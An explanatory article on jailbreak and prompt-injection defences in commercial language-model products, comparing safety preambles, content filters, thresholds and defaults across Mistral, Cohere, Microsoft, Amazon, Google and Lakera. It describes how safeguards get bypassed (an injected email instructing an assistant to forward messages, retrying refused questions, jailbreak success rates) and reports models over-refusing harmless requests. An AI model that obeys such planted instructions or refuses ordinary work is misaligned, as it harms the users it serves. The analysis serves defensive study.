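# Jailbreak defences in production language model systems and who answers for them

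## What a prompt-security layer does to a request

Companies that offer a language model to the public usually put other software between the model and the user. This software, called the prompt-security layer, can add instructions to a request, check the request or the answer for harmful content, block either of them, or send the request to a different model. Vendors sell it as "guardrails", "safeguards" or "content filters". It works while the system is running, so a company can change it without retraining the model.

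Three parties have a stake in how a prompt-security layer behaves. The provider supplies the model or the filter, the deployer configures it and builds a product on top of it, and the user writes the prompts. One company can be both provider and deployer, as Anthropic is when someone uses its model Claude in its own app. Often they are separate firms, and the user may never learn the provider's name.

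Suppose a system administrator at a hospital receives a suspicious email with a script attached. She pastes both into a help assistant that a software firm has built on a provider's model, and asks what the script would do if a colleague ran it. Her question is harmless, but it contains malicious code, which is one of the things filters look for.

### From the keyboard to the model and back

The deployer's software puts a system prompt in front of the user's question to tell the model how to behave. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US standards agency NIST, notes that these instructions may carry more trust than other input. Instructions about safety form a safety preamble, which can be one sentence or several pages. Adding a preamble requires no training, but it is only text, and the model can fail to follow it.

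The layer can also insert text later, but only when a request looks suspicious. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says, for example, that the company can automatically add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer when a user may be trying to produce spam or malware. The administrator's script could plausibly trigger this.

The request next goes through the input filter. A filter is a classifier, often a language model itself, that scores text for harmful content or attempted misuse and triggers an action. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the sequence for the filters that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers its customers. The service checks the input against all of the deployer's policies in parallel. If the input violates any of them, the service discards the model's run and sends the user a message that the deployer configured in advance.

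How much of the request the filter reads matters as much as how well it scores. According to Microsoft's documentation for the classic version of its Foundry platform, the filter examines the latest user message by default. It checks documents for hidden instructions only if the deployer has marked them as documents and switched that check on. If the deployer's software leaves an email unmarked, the filter treats it as the administrator's own words. Anthropic's consumer apps check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results. Text the user never typed can therefore set off the checks, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* warns.

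If the request gets through, the model may still decline it, because the provider has trained it to. Anthropic describes training Claude to turn down harmful illegal requests and to recognise attempts to generate malicious code. This refusal is not part of the layer. The model words it, and there is no setting that lets a deployer adjust it. The two defences are not independent, though. Vassilev and colleagues point out that filters built from language models are themselves open to attack and may fail on the same attacks as the models they monitor. A filter that shares the model's blind spots adds less protection than its own catch rate suggests.

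The answer then goes through an output filter, which has an advantage over the input filter because it can check the model's actual response. Most chat products show an answer as the model writes it, so the filter has to judge unfinished text. Redpanda, a software company whose gateway sits between deployers and the models they use, handles this for most providers by holding each batch of text until the filter has cleared it. If a batch fails, the caller gets a configured message and the stream ends, but the gateway does not recall batches it has already sent.

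The second check, on the model's output, added little in one test. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which proposes a detector of that name, reports a success rate against jailbreaks of 93.1% at the input and 93.9% overall on an open model, ChatGLM3-6B. The best competing defence reached 72.0% overall.

Some assistants can send emails, query databases and run code as well as answer questions. Red Hat, the enterprise software company, places a further set of controls on these actions. The model may propose an action, but the surrounding software decides whether to authorise it. If the hospital's assistant could execute scripts, this control would matter more to the administrator than any filtering of her sentence.

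The last point of intervention is after the answer has arrived, when providers and deployers can search their logs for patterns that no single exchange reveals. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries to find accounts whose requests appear harmful only in aggregate. Log review cannot take back an answer, but it can affect how the provider or deployer treats the account afterwards.

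### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The layer guards against two attacks that people often confuse. The first is a jailbreak, in which the user prompts a model in a way that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works for a whole class of prohibited answers. It worries providers more than a single bad answer does, because anyone who learns the technique can reuse it for every question in the class.

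In a prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user. They try to redirect the model by placing instructions in material it reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or a document. The administrator's suspicious email, for example, might contain an instruction for any AI assistant to forward her other messages to a stranger. This can work because, as Red Hat explains, current models process the developer's instructions and the user's data as a single stream of text, with no built-in way to tell them apart.

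People use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing it when they meant jailbreaking, which he considers a different thing. Vassilev and colleagues use the term broadly, for any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a trusted prompt, and call the attack "indirect" when a third party plants the text. The narrower sense, in which a third party is always involved, is useful because it keeps attention on the victim.

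A deployer's response should also depend on who the victim is. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* suggests that deployers consider throttling or banning users who keep trying to get around the safeguards. That makes sense for jailbreakers, but doing it to the administrator would punish the person under attack. For injections, Anthropic instead advises screening what the tools return and limiting the data and actions the model can reach. If a filter reports "malicious instructions found" without recording where the text came from, the deployer has no way to choose between these responses.

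Providers look for both weaknesses by red-teaming, or making authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards. They report the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Vassilev and colleagues caution that such evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find.

### What happens after a flag

Flagging a request does not block or change it. Somebody has to decide what the software does next, and the options differ a good deal in what the user can notice.

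| Action | What the software does | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Stops the request or the answer | A fixed message, or an answer that breaks off |
| Warn | Sends a notice, with or without a block | A statement that the request may break the rules |
| Rewrite | Masks or rephrases part of the text | Placeholders in an answer; usually nothing if the change was to the request |
| Add instructions | Puts extra text into the system prompt | An answer, perhaps a more guarded one, with no reason given |
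| Fall back | Sends the request to another, usually weaker, model | A notice and a label, if the product shows them |
| Restrict the account | Applies stricter filters, slows the service, suspends or closes the account | More refusals than other people get, or no access |

The message shown for a block can be terse, such as the error "Output blocked by content filtering policy" that some Claude users have seen, which Anthropic explains on a help page. Rewriting has narrower uses than blocking. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that masking in Amazon's service works only with the filters for sensitive information, where it replaces a name or email address with a tag. The service also has a detect mode, which records what the filter found but leaves the text unchanged, so a deployer can test a filter before it affects users.

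What the user sees when a request falls back to another model depends on how they reach the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a notice says that the model has switched, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The user can turn automatic switching off, in which case the conversation pauses instead. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a deployer who reaches the same models through the programming interface has no fallback until they configure it. Without it, a declined request returns an ordinary response marked "refusal", usually with a policy area such as "cyber" and a short explanation. The software firm that built the hospital administrator's assistant decides whether to show her that explanation.

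Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says that the company may apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly violate its policies, and lift the filters after a period with few or no violations. As a result, two people can type the same sentence and get different results. The provider may be unable to tell end users apart when they all use a deployer's account. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* invites deployers to pass along a scrambled identifier for each user, but does not require it.

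Added instructions and silent rewrites are the hardest actions to contest, because a user who gets a steered answer has little reason to think it is anything but the model's best effort. When a request is blocked, the user knows it and can rephrase, complain or go elsewhere. Mistaken steering produces few complaints, so a provider that judged its safeguards by complaints would undercount these mistakes.

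### Thresholds, and why most blocked requests can be harmless

A filter might score each request from 0 to 1 and act on any that reach a set score, called the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter, so it catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones. A harmless request that the filter treats as harmful is a false positive, and a harmful request that scores below the threshold is a missed attack.

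If 100 of one million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of them stops 95 and misses 5. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the 10,094 requests it blocks are harmful. If the false-positive rate is 0.05% instead, the filter blocks about 500 harmless requests along with the same 95 harmful ones, so still only about 16% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

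The general formula is

share of blocks that are harmful = (c × b) / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

where c is the catch rate, b the share of all requests that are harmful, and f the false-positive rate. When b is tiny, f dominates the result.

The example compares two filters and favours the second by leaving its catch rate at 95%. Raising the threshold on a single filter normally lowers its catch rate too. If reducing the false-positive rate to 0.05% meant catching 60 harmful requests instead of 95, about 11% of blocked requests would be harmful and 40 attacks would get through instead of 5. Whether the trade is worth making depends on what those 35 extra answers could do, which these figures don't measure.

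Real filters spread across this range. On one set of benign prompts, *GuardrailAgent* measured false-positive rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard, 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation filter and 1.6% for its own detector. At the lowest and highest of these rates, a filter would block about 1,000 and 22,000 harmless requests out of the million. This extrapolation is risky because live traffic can differ from a test set. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) makes this point about detectors that read a model's internal signals. AUROC is a standard measure of how well a detector's scores separate harmful from harmless text across all thresholds, and a good value does not guarantee protection at the very low false-positive rates that public products need. The paper recommends first setting a maximum false-positive rate, then reporting the catch rate for each family of attacks and the false-positive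 rate on realistic traffic.

The share of harmful requests in the traffic can affect the proportion of correct alerts more than any other factor. *StepShield* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, tested one that caught 95.4% of rogue behaviour with a false-positive rate of 5.6%. In its test set, 8.1% of cases were rogue, a rate the paper treats as realistic, and about 60% of the monitor's alerts were correct. A cruder monitor based on fixed patterns flagged 78% of the harmless cases, and only 9% of its alerts were correct. If the better monitor kept the same error rates on traffic where one case in 10,000 is harmful, about one alert in 590 would be correct.

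### Who bears the cost of a mistake

Missed attacks and false positives harm different people. The provider has most to fear from a missed attack, because its model will have supplied the dangerous answer. The deployer loses customers when the assistant refuses ordinary work. The user wants an answer, but she also wants protection from whoever wrote the suspicious email, so a lax filter can also harm her.

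Anthropic charges deployers for refusals that arrive before any output if they concern biology, the development of competing AI models, or attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It says these are the categories where it measures few false positives. It does not charge for such refusals under "cyber", where it says benign security work can also trigger the filter. The software firm would therefore pay nothing if the provider's filter blocked the administrator's request before any output, but she would still have no answer about the script.

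Control is also divided. AWS automatically updates the models behind its filters, so a deployer's safeguards can change even when the deployer has changed nothing, and it advises customers to keep testing. Anthropic's *I'm planning to launch a product using the Claude API* calls safety "a shared responsibility" and describes committed partners as a second line of defence. That is fair, but it doesn't establish who answers for a particular refusal.

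To find out who answers for a defence, it helps to ask who wrote the rule, who sets its strictness, who learns that it has been applied, and who can check it. In the hospital case, the provider may have written the rule about malware and the software firm may have chosen the threshold. The firm's software receives the reason for the refusal if the provider sends one, and the firm can run its own test requests. The administrator sees a message saying that the assistant cannot help, but she cannot tell from it whether a preamble, a filter or the model itself caused the refusal.

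## Safety instructions that customers can switch on: Mistral and Cohere

A safety preamble requires the fewest resources of any part of the prompt-security layer. Two model companies, Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, made it a setting. The deployer adds one parameter to a request, and the provider inserts a safety instruction into the text the model reads. Both companies published their wording, so outsiders could test Mistral's.

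### Mistral's safe prompt

Mistral's setting was an on/off flag called `safe_prompt`, which turned on a safety instruction of four sentences and 26 words. Mistral AI's *Safe Prompt* prints the instruction in full. It opens with a request for "care, respect, and truth" and closes with one for fairness and positivity. Only one sentence covers what to leave out, namely "harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content". The page doesn't define any of those words, and "negative" could include criticism in a restaurant review.

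In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) report that the model declined all 175 unsafe requests they sent it with this prompt in place. They also measured the prompt's effect on MT Bench, which scores a model's conversational answers out of 10. The model averaged 6.84 with no system prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's, and 6.38 with the much longer prompt that Meta had written for its own model, Llama 2. Each figure is the mean of ten runs, and the gaps are much larger than the variation between runs.

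To illustrate the difference, Jiang and colleagues asked two models how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. Mistral 7B answered correctly with Mistral's prompt on, while Llama 2 13B refused with Meta's prompt on. Both answered correctly with no prompt. The MT Bench figures are better evidence because this example compares two models as well as two prompts.

The perfect score is hard to interpret because Jiang and colleagues did not report how many of the 175 requests the model declined without the prompt. Zero failures in 175 is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 1.7% on similar requests.

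*XSTest* (2023) is a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that look alarming, such as a question about building a weapon in the game Minecraft. Its researchers sent Mistral examples of unsafe answers from the plain model. Shortly afterwards, the company added a note that the model was intentionally unmoderated and created a version with a guardrail prompt.

The model fully refused 23.5% of the 200 unsafe requests without that prompt and 87.5% with it. Even with the prompt, it complied fully with seven, including requests for help with theft and fraud. Full or partial refusals of the harmless prompts rose from 4 to 47 out of 250. One of these refusals was to a supposed film director who wanted to blow up a fake hospital on set. The model was also inconsistent, refusing to argue for discrimination against Romani or non-binary people but readily arguing for it against trans and disabled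 people.

A refusal rate of 47 in 250 would be far too high an estimate for ordinary traffic, because the harmless prompts in *XSTest* were chosen to resemble harmful ones. But the hospital administrator's question about a suspicious script also resembles a harmful one, so a rate measured on such prompts may be a better guide for people in her position than an average over all users.

### Cohere's two modes

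Cohere announced its version in *Introducing Safety Modes* (August 2024) as a way to give enterprise customers more control over guardrails. The `safety_mode` parameter selects which of two instructions Cohere inserts into the prompt. Cohere's *Safety Modes* prints both instructions.

Each instruction requires the model to reject requests for child sexual abuse material. The STRICT instruction also forbids content related to violence, hate, misinformation or sex "to any amount", as well as profanity and instructions for regulated, controlled or illegal activities. The CONTEXTUAL instruction, which is the default, allows information and creative writing about violence, hate, misinformation and sex, as long as the answer could not "directly or indirectly lead to harmful outcomes".

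Cohere illustrates the difference between its STRICT and CONTEXTUAL modes with the request "Explain in gory detail how people died of the plague." In STRICT mode, the model apologises and explains that describing gruesome deaths can be highly sensitive and cause distress. In CONTEXTUAL mode, it names the bacterium, explains how fleas on rats spread it, and describes the suffering.

The request is equally harmless in both cases. STRICT mode widens the range of subjects the model should avoid, but doesn't make it better at spotting danger. The refusal is therefore correct by the deployer's rule, though a history student would reasonably regard it as a mistake. Anyone counting false positives for a preamble has to decide whose rule to count against, and a deployer who chose STRICT has already decided that for the student.

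Customers can turn the instruction off only on Cohere's older models. On Command R7B, released in late 2024, and later models, they can choose only between STRICT and CONTEXTUAL. Some protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, stay on whatever the setting.

STRICT mode also stops applying when the deployer gives the model tools to call or documents to answer from. Cohere then uses CONTEXTUAL, regardless of the value in the request, and its page mentions no error or warning. A school could choose STRICT for a homework assistant and later connect it to the school library. The model would then answer the plague question, even though the school's software was still requesting STRICT. Cohere describes the modes as "not yet configurable" with these parameters, which suggests a technical gap rather than a policy. The gap is awkward for a product aimed at enterprises,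 which commonly use such models to search company documents.

*Command A* (2025), the technical report on one of Cohere's later models, explains why the modes belong to the hosted service. When Cohere deploys the model for an enterprise partner, it controls the preamble and can use it to adjust the model's behaviour. It has no such control when other people download the model and run it themselves. Cohere therefore trains a basic level of safety into the model and treats the modes as an addition, so a jailbreak that defeats the preamble still has to defeat that training.

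### Why a preamble changes the answer

A language model chooses each word based on all the text before it. A preamble is part of that text, so it can alter the answer without any change to the model. It might help the model recognise harmful requests, or it might make the model more likely to refuse requests in general.

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested these two explanations in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. They wrote 100 pairs of "how to" questions, with the same verb in both questions of a pair, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They put the questions to eight open models with and without safety prompts, including a slightly reworded version of Mistral's. For each question, they recorded and plotted the numbers that the model computes internally just before it starts to answer.

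Harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups on the plots even without a safety prompt. Adding one did not noticeably separate them further, but moved both groups in roughly the same direction, towards the region where the model refuses more often. This fits better with the second explanation, that the models could already tell the questions apart and the prompt made them more likely to refuse.

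This resembles lowering a filter's threshold, except that a deployer can move a threshold in small steps. A deployer can adjust a preamble only by rewording it, and the effect of the wording depends on the model. Llama 2's chat model refused every harmful question in the test without its safety prompt, so adding the prompt could only add mistakes. With the prompt, the share of harmless questions it refused at least once in 20 attempts rose from 4% to 21%.

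Repeating the questions also showed that Mistral's safety prompt failed on more of them than a single attempt would reveal. Zheng and colleagues collected 20 answers to each of the 100 harmful questions from the first version of Mistral 7B's chat model. Without a safety prompt, 1,047 of the 2,000 answers complied. With Mistral's prompt, 109 did, or about 5%. Those 109 answers covered 31 different questions, so a user who retried each question up to 19 times would have obtained an answer to nearly a third of them.

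The same 26-word prompt, lightly edited, also had very different effects on two versions of Mistral's chat model. On a second set of harmful requests, phrased as commands, it reduced compliance from 86% to 72% in the first version and from 51% to 5% in the second. A deployer who tested the prompt on one version would have learned little about its effect on the other.

A model reads the preamble in the same stream as the user's text, which is why the preamble can influence its output but can also be overridden. Training can teach a model to give the system prompt more weight, but nothing prevents later text from outweighing it. Someone attempting a jailbreak can write much more than the 26 words of Mistral's safety prompt and can revise the attempt after every failure.

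Cohere's earlier instructions told the model to reject any attempt to override its safety constraints, though an instruction like this is itself only more text. The earlier instructions also told the model to refuse to generate lottery numbers. Neither line appears in the instructions Cohere publishes for Command R7B and Command A.

### Tests against jailbreaks

None of the results so far involve a disguised request. The best-known test of a preamble against real jailbreaks is *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023). Its "self-reminder" wraps the user's request in text that tells ChatGPT to be responsible and to avoid harmful or misleading content. The team combined 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website with 10 harmful instructions and ran each of the 580 resulting test cases five times.

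| Model | Attacks that succeeded without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.21% | 19.34% |
| GPT-4 | 20.00% | 4.65% |
| Llama 2 13B | 14.17% | 4.97% |
| Vicuna 13B | 86.69% | 69.62% |

Cutting ChatGPT's failures by more than two thirds is impressive for a defence that takes a minute to add. But the figures probably overstate how well a setting like Mistral's would work. The self-reminder puts text before and after the request, while `safe_prompt` put it only before, and Xie and colleagues found that a reminder placed only before the request worked less well than the full version. They also kept only jailbreaks that succeeded against undefended ChatGPT more than 20% of the time, which raises the success rate without the defence.

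The jailbreaks were public ones whose writers had no reason to consider this defence. Xie and colleagues also tried two attacks designed to evade the reminder, and it was generally still effective. It was much less effective against a multi-step attack to extract email addresses. For the more common kind of address, that attack succeeded in 93% of attempts without the reminder and 80% with it.

They also used 12 benchmarks to check whether the reminder harmed ordinary use, in tasks such as summarising, translating and judging the tone of a film review. Scores hardly changed on most, and the largest drop was from 72.9% to 69.0%. These tasks give a model little reason to refuse, so the result is compatible with the many false refusals in *XSTest*. A deployer who tested only on tasks like these would conclude that a preamble has little effect on ordinary use.

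The reminder cut successful attacks on Vicuna, an open model whose makers had not concentrated on safety training, by about a fifth, compared with roughly two thirds or more for the other three models. Xie and colleagues suggest that a reminder works only if the model has values to be reminded of. But Zheng and colleagues got a large effect with Orca 2, another model without extensive safety training. It complied with 82% of requests under an automated jailbreak attack, and with 8% when Llama 2's safety prompt was added in front. The two studies used different attacks and models, so they do not directly contradict each other, but safety training does not seem to be strictly required for a safety prompt to work.

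Researchers now use the self-reminder mainly as a baseline for newer defences. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) puts Xie and colleagues' original wording before and after the request. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) puts a randomly chosen reminder before the request. In *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), the model writes comments on its previous answer and adds them to later prompts. Scores for "self-reminder" in different papers can therefore refer to different defences.

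The self-reminder did poorly in one recent test. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (2026) tested it on three diffusion language models, which fill in gaps across a passage instead of writing from left to right. The paper's attack still succeeded in 69.5% to 72.0% of cases on one standard benchmark. The attack exploits this gap-filling, so the figures may not carry over to ordinary chat models. Neither this test nor one on the ChatGPT of 2023 can show how much a preamble protects the large commercial systems of 2026.

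### From a prompt to a filter

Mistral has since deprecated `safe_prompt` and advises customers to use Custom Guardrails instead. In this feature, a classifier scores each request by category, and the deployer sets a threshold for each category. Mistral first offered the scoring service as a separate product in November 2024, with nine categories (Mistral AI, *Mistral Moderation API*, 2024). The current version has eleven, including one for jailbreak attempts.

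Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* gives an example in which the deployer has set the threshold for sexual content to 0.1. A request scores 0.3, so the service blocks it and returns an error with the score and threshold for each category. The same request scored 0.05 for self-harm, below that category's threshold of 0.1, but exceeding one threshold is enough for the service to block a request.

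A lower threshold is stricter. With a threshold of 0.4, the same request would have passed. Setting a category to 1 disables it, so a deployer who entered 1 hoping for maximum protection would get none in that category. Mistral's example sets the violence and hate thresholds to 1.0, so no score in either category could have stopped the request.

Unlike a preamble, Mistral's classifier gives the deployer scores, both for requests that pass and for those it blocks, so the deployer can see how close ordinary users come to the threshold and adjust it. Mistral intends to keep improving the classifier, however, and warns that customers who rely on the scores may need to recalibrate. It also does not explain whether a score of 0.3 reflects the severity of the content or the classifier's confidence, and commercial filters differ on which they report.

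Custom Guardrails check the request before it reaches the model but do not check the answer, even if a jailbreak gets past the classifier. A deployer who wants answers checked has to send them to the scoring service separately and write code to act on the result. The old preamble was part of the model's prompt, so it could also influence the answer. Deployers can use both, because Mistral published the preamble's 26 words and anyone can paste them into a system prompt.

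### When the filter itself fails

Mistral's moderation filter runs as a separate service, which can fail. Deployers can choose what happens to requests when it does through an option called `block_on_error`. If the option is true, Mistral blocks the request and returns an error that identifies the cause, which engineers call failing closed. If it is false, Mistral presumably fails open, letting requests through unchecked, since the option would otherwise have little purpose, but Mistral does not say so explicitly. It also does not state which behaviour applies if the deployer leaves the option out.

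If 100 requests in a million are harmful, an outage that lasts for 10,000 requests will include about one harmful request. Failing closed blocks 9,999 harmless requests to stop it, while failing open lets it reach the model, which may still refuse. Failing open seems better for an office assistant. For a service used by children, or one whose model could supply something very dangerous, a single harmful answer might matter more than an hour of lost service.

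If the filter fails closed, users complain within minutes because the assistant stops working. If it fails open, the assistant appears to work normally, and the deployer finds out only by monitoring for errors. A preamble cannot have a separate outage because it is sent with each request. It fails in individual answers, without producing an error message.

### Templates that deployers edit

Microsoft's *Safety system message templates* provides wording on harmful content, copyright and unsupported claims, which deployers copy into their own system prompts and adapt rather than switch on. Microsoft advises them to add one component at a time and test it with an ordinary request, a borderline request and an attempt to get around the rules. It recommends removing constraints if the model refuses too often, and tightening the wording and adding a content filter if unsafe content still appears.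 This advice fits what Zheng and colleagues found, since wording that reduces one of these errors tends to increase the other.

Some of the templates are specific to a model. To prevent demeaning content about disability, Microsoft suggests three rules for OpenAI's GPT-5 and eleven for Meta's Llama 4. It also warns that adversarial prompting can bypass safety messages and that the messages need continuing evaluation as models change.

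Copying a safety instruction from a template shifts responsibility for it to the deployer. A deployer who sets `safe_prompt` or `safety_mode` only chooses a rule the provider wrote, while one who edits a Microsoft template creates its own rule. Microsoft's page shows the original text, but a user who wants to know what her assistant was told would have to ask the deployer.

### What a customer can check

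Publishing the text lets customers compare the rule with their own policy before buying. A newspaper, for example, can see that STRICT mode would be useless for crime reporting. Publication also makes experiments possible. *XSTest* compared the same model with and without Mistral's prompt, and Zheng and colleagues ran a version of the prompt on other developers' models.

Customers using newer Cohere models can still send the same requests in STRICT and CONTEXTUAL mode and compare the answers, but they can no longer remove the safety instruction to test the model without it. Running a downloaded copy only partly gets around this restriction. In *The `safety_mode` parameter*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, jukofyork asked whether people could control the mode on an open Cohere model. Another user reported finding a "Safety Preamble" in the model's files. Cohere's staff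 answered that the setting was available only through the company's own interface for the time being.

Publishing an instruction also does not prove that the provider sends it. Cohere labels its current instructions as being for Command R7B and Command A, but the code samples beside them use a newer model, Command A+. Customers of the newer model have to assume that the wording carried over. In its text for an older interface, Cohere's *Safety Modes* gives "NONE" as the value that switches the feature off, but the code sample below uses "OFF". These are small errors, but customers who cannot see the final prompt have only the documentation to rely on, and a provider could add text without publishing it.

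Even the exact wording of a preamble may not determine its effect. Zheng and colleagues developed a method that converts a written safety prompt into numbers inside the model and then tunes those numbers. Tuning Llama 2's prompt reduced average compliance with harmful commands from 10.3% to 1.4% and also reduced false refusals. When they translated 24 tuned prompts back into the nearest words, 18 were identical to the original text. There is no sign that Mistral or Cohere has used this method. But a provider that did could publish the original text word for word, and customers who tested that text would get different results.

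## Strictness settings in commercial filters: Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Lakera

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Lakera mostly offer deployers a few named strictness levels, such as low, medium and high, whereas Mistral's deployers set numeric thresholds. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell filters alongside the models on their cloud platforms. Lakera, a security company whose product is now called Check Point AI Guardrails, sells a filter without a model.

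These companies use similar names for their strictness settings, but the levels can measure different things. "High" is the strictest level in one product and the most lenient in another.

### Severity and confidence

Microsoft's filter checks text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rates its severity in each category as safe, low, medium or high. Microsoft publishes an example for every level. "I hate you! You are so stupid" is low-severity hate, while a call to wipe out an identity group is high. The deployer chooses the lowest level that the filter will block.

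A strict severity setting can block messages sent without harmful intent. Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm content is a message from a bereaved person who is having thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. A deployer who chose the strictest setting to protect vulnerable people would block that message before the model could reply.

Amazon's filter rates its confidence that text belongs to a harmful category. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists four confidence levels (none, low, medium and high) and six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. The filter would probably rate "You are so stupid" as an insult with high confidence, and would then block it at every filter strength except "None". Microsoft's filter would let the sentence through at its default setting, because the insult is mild.

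Conversely, a vague message that might be a bomb threat would be very serious if real, but a filter can't be sure what it means. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, Google's filter gives each answer from its Gemini models both a probability and a severity score between 0 and 1 in four categories: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. One sample answer scores 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content, which Google labels high, but only 0.43 for its severity, which Google labels medium.

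When a deployer sets a threshold through Google's programming interface, the filter by default blocks an answer if either score reaches it. The deployer can choose to use only the probability score. Google's web console always uses only that score, so a team that tests a level there and then sets the same level in code may find that the filter blocks more answers.

A Google code sample shows how the strictest level can wrongly block an answer. The prompt is an instruction to Gemini to be as mean as possible and list five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The filter blocks the answer as harassment, with a probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31, both of which count as medium. The answer would have passed with the threshold set to "high".

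Google also sells Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and answers for applications on Google's cloud or elsewhere. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* defines the service's strictness levels by confidence alone. Lakera's *Policies* does the same for levels L1 to L4, and describes L1 as lenient and L4 as paranoid.

| Filter | What the levels measure | From most lenient to strictest |
|---|---|---|
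| Microsoft content filters | Severity | High, medium, low |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Confidence | Low, medium, high |
| Gemini safety settings | Probability, with or without severity | Only high, medium and above, low and above |
| Google Model Armor | Confidence | High, medium and above, low and above |
| Lakera | Confidence | L1, L2, L3, L4 |

Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which look for jailbreaks and prompt injections, have no strictness levels and return a yes or a no. A deployer who finds them too strict can only set them to report without blocking or switch them off.

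### The same request at "high"

A history teacher might ask an assistant how the perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide organised the killings. Microsoft's definitions list history among the safe contexts for violent terms, but they also place historical references to genocide at medium severity, even when the text doesn't endorse it. The request could fall under either definition, so this example assumes the filter rates it medium.

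Amazon's filter has to judge whether the question is harmful violent content. Assume that it sees some warning signs but has only low confidence.

| Level the deployer chose | Microsoft: medium severity | Amazon: low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Blocked | Allowed |
| Medium | Blocked | Allowed |
| High | Allowed | Blocked |

Both ratings are assumptions, but the rules for turning them into a decision come from the companies' documentation. Microsoft's "high" setting acts only on highly severe content, while Amazon's acts even on content rated harmful with low confidence. If Amazon's filter had given the question a medium confidence rating instead, its "medium" setting would also block the question, and only "low" and "none" would let it through.

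Microsoft's documentation reverses its own strictness scale. In its newer guide to guardrails, Microsoft labels the low threshold "least restrictive" and the high threshold "most restrictive", but according to the descriptions beside those labels, the low threshold flags everything from low severity upwards and the high threshold flags only the most severe content. Microsoft also advises deployers to start restrictive by beginning with "higher severity thresholds", which would give them the most lenient setting.

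Some labels are clearer. In a Microsoft training exercise, *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content*, students raise the control for hate to "Highest blocking". In a developer reference, Google Cloud adds "block more" and "block less" to two of its thresholds. Without such labels, a deployer can find out which way a scale runs by sending a few mild test requests at each end.

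### Defaults, and permission to switch filters off

Microsoft's *Configure content filters* lists medium as the default for all four categories, in both requests and answers. Any customer can change it to low or high. For OpenAI's models, customers need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter partly or fully off, and only "managed customers" may apply through the form for modified filters. According to the page, it is not currently possible to become a managed customer.

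New customers therefore cannot get approval through this process, though government customers have a separate form. An earlier version of the guide, *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, carried the same notice, so the closure isn't recent. A charity that wanted to use a model to analyse extremist propaganda could choose the high threshold, but the filter would still block the most severe material.

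The rule for turning off content filtering depends on the model and on how Microsoft hosts it. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* covers models that customers use through what the company calls serverless deployments. Deployers of these models can turn filtering off with a toggle, at the start or later, and the page mentions no approval requirement.

Any customer can also switch off Prompt Shields. By default, the shield against jailbreaks is on and the one against instructions hidden in documents is off. If the software firm in the hospital example had accepted these defaults, its assistant would have checked the administrator's messages for jailbreak attempts but not the suspicious email she received for hidden instructions.

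Microsoft also requires approval before a customer can run the four harm filters without blocking. Amazon, Model Armor and Lakera let deployers do this without approval. Microsoft's customers can still run a partial test without approval, because the service can report severity levels for content that passes. They can set the threshold to high and count how many requests a medium threshold would have blocked.

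Deployers using Amazon's filter can set any category to "None", and AWS describes no approval step. According to Turbot's *Policy*, a reference page from a cloud-management software company, the defaults in Amazon's console are medium for the five categories of harmful content and high for prompt attacks. Deployers can also choose different levels for requests and answers.

Google has loosened its defaults. Google's current *Safety settings* lists the adjustable filters as off by default and gives the model's "inherent safety" as the reason. In an earlier version, Google blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm by default. On Google Cloud, "off" has been the default since Gemini 2.5 Flash, although a sample on the same page still gives medium as the default. A deployer who had never chosen a level could apparently lose the filter by upgrading the model.

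Google's filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information stay on at every setting. Google also restricts who can use `BLOCK_NONE`, which lets every answer through but still returns the scores. The "Off" setting returns no scores. It is therefore easier to turn off Gemini's adjustable filters than to let every answer through and see what they would have caught.

Lakera, by contrast, defaults to its strictest level, L4, at which it predicts more false positives but very few missed attacks. If the deployer's software doesn't send a project identifier, Lakera applies a default policy that runs all of its standard guardrails at L4. These defaults are close to the opposite of what Lakera recommends in a guide for new customers, which is to start without blocking and then block leniently.

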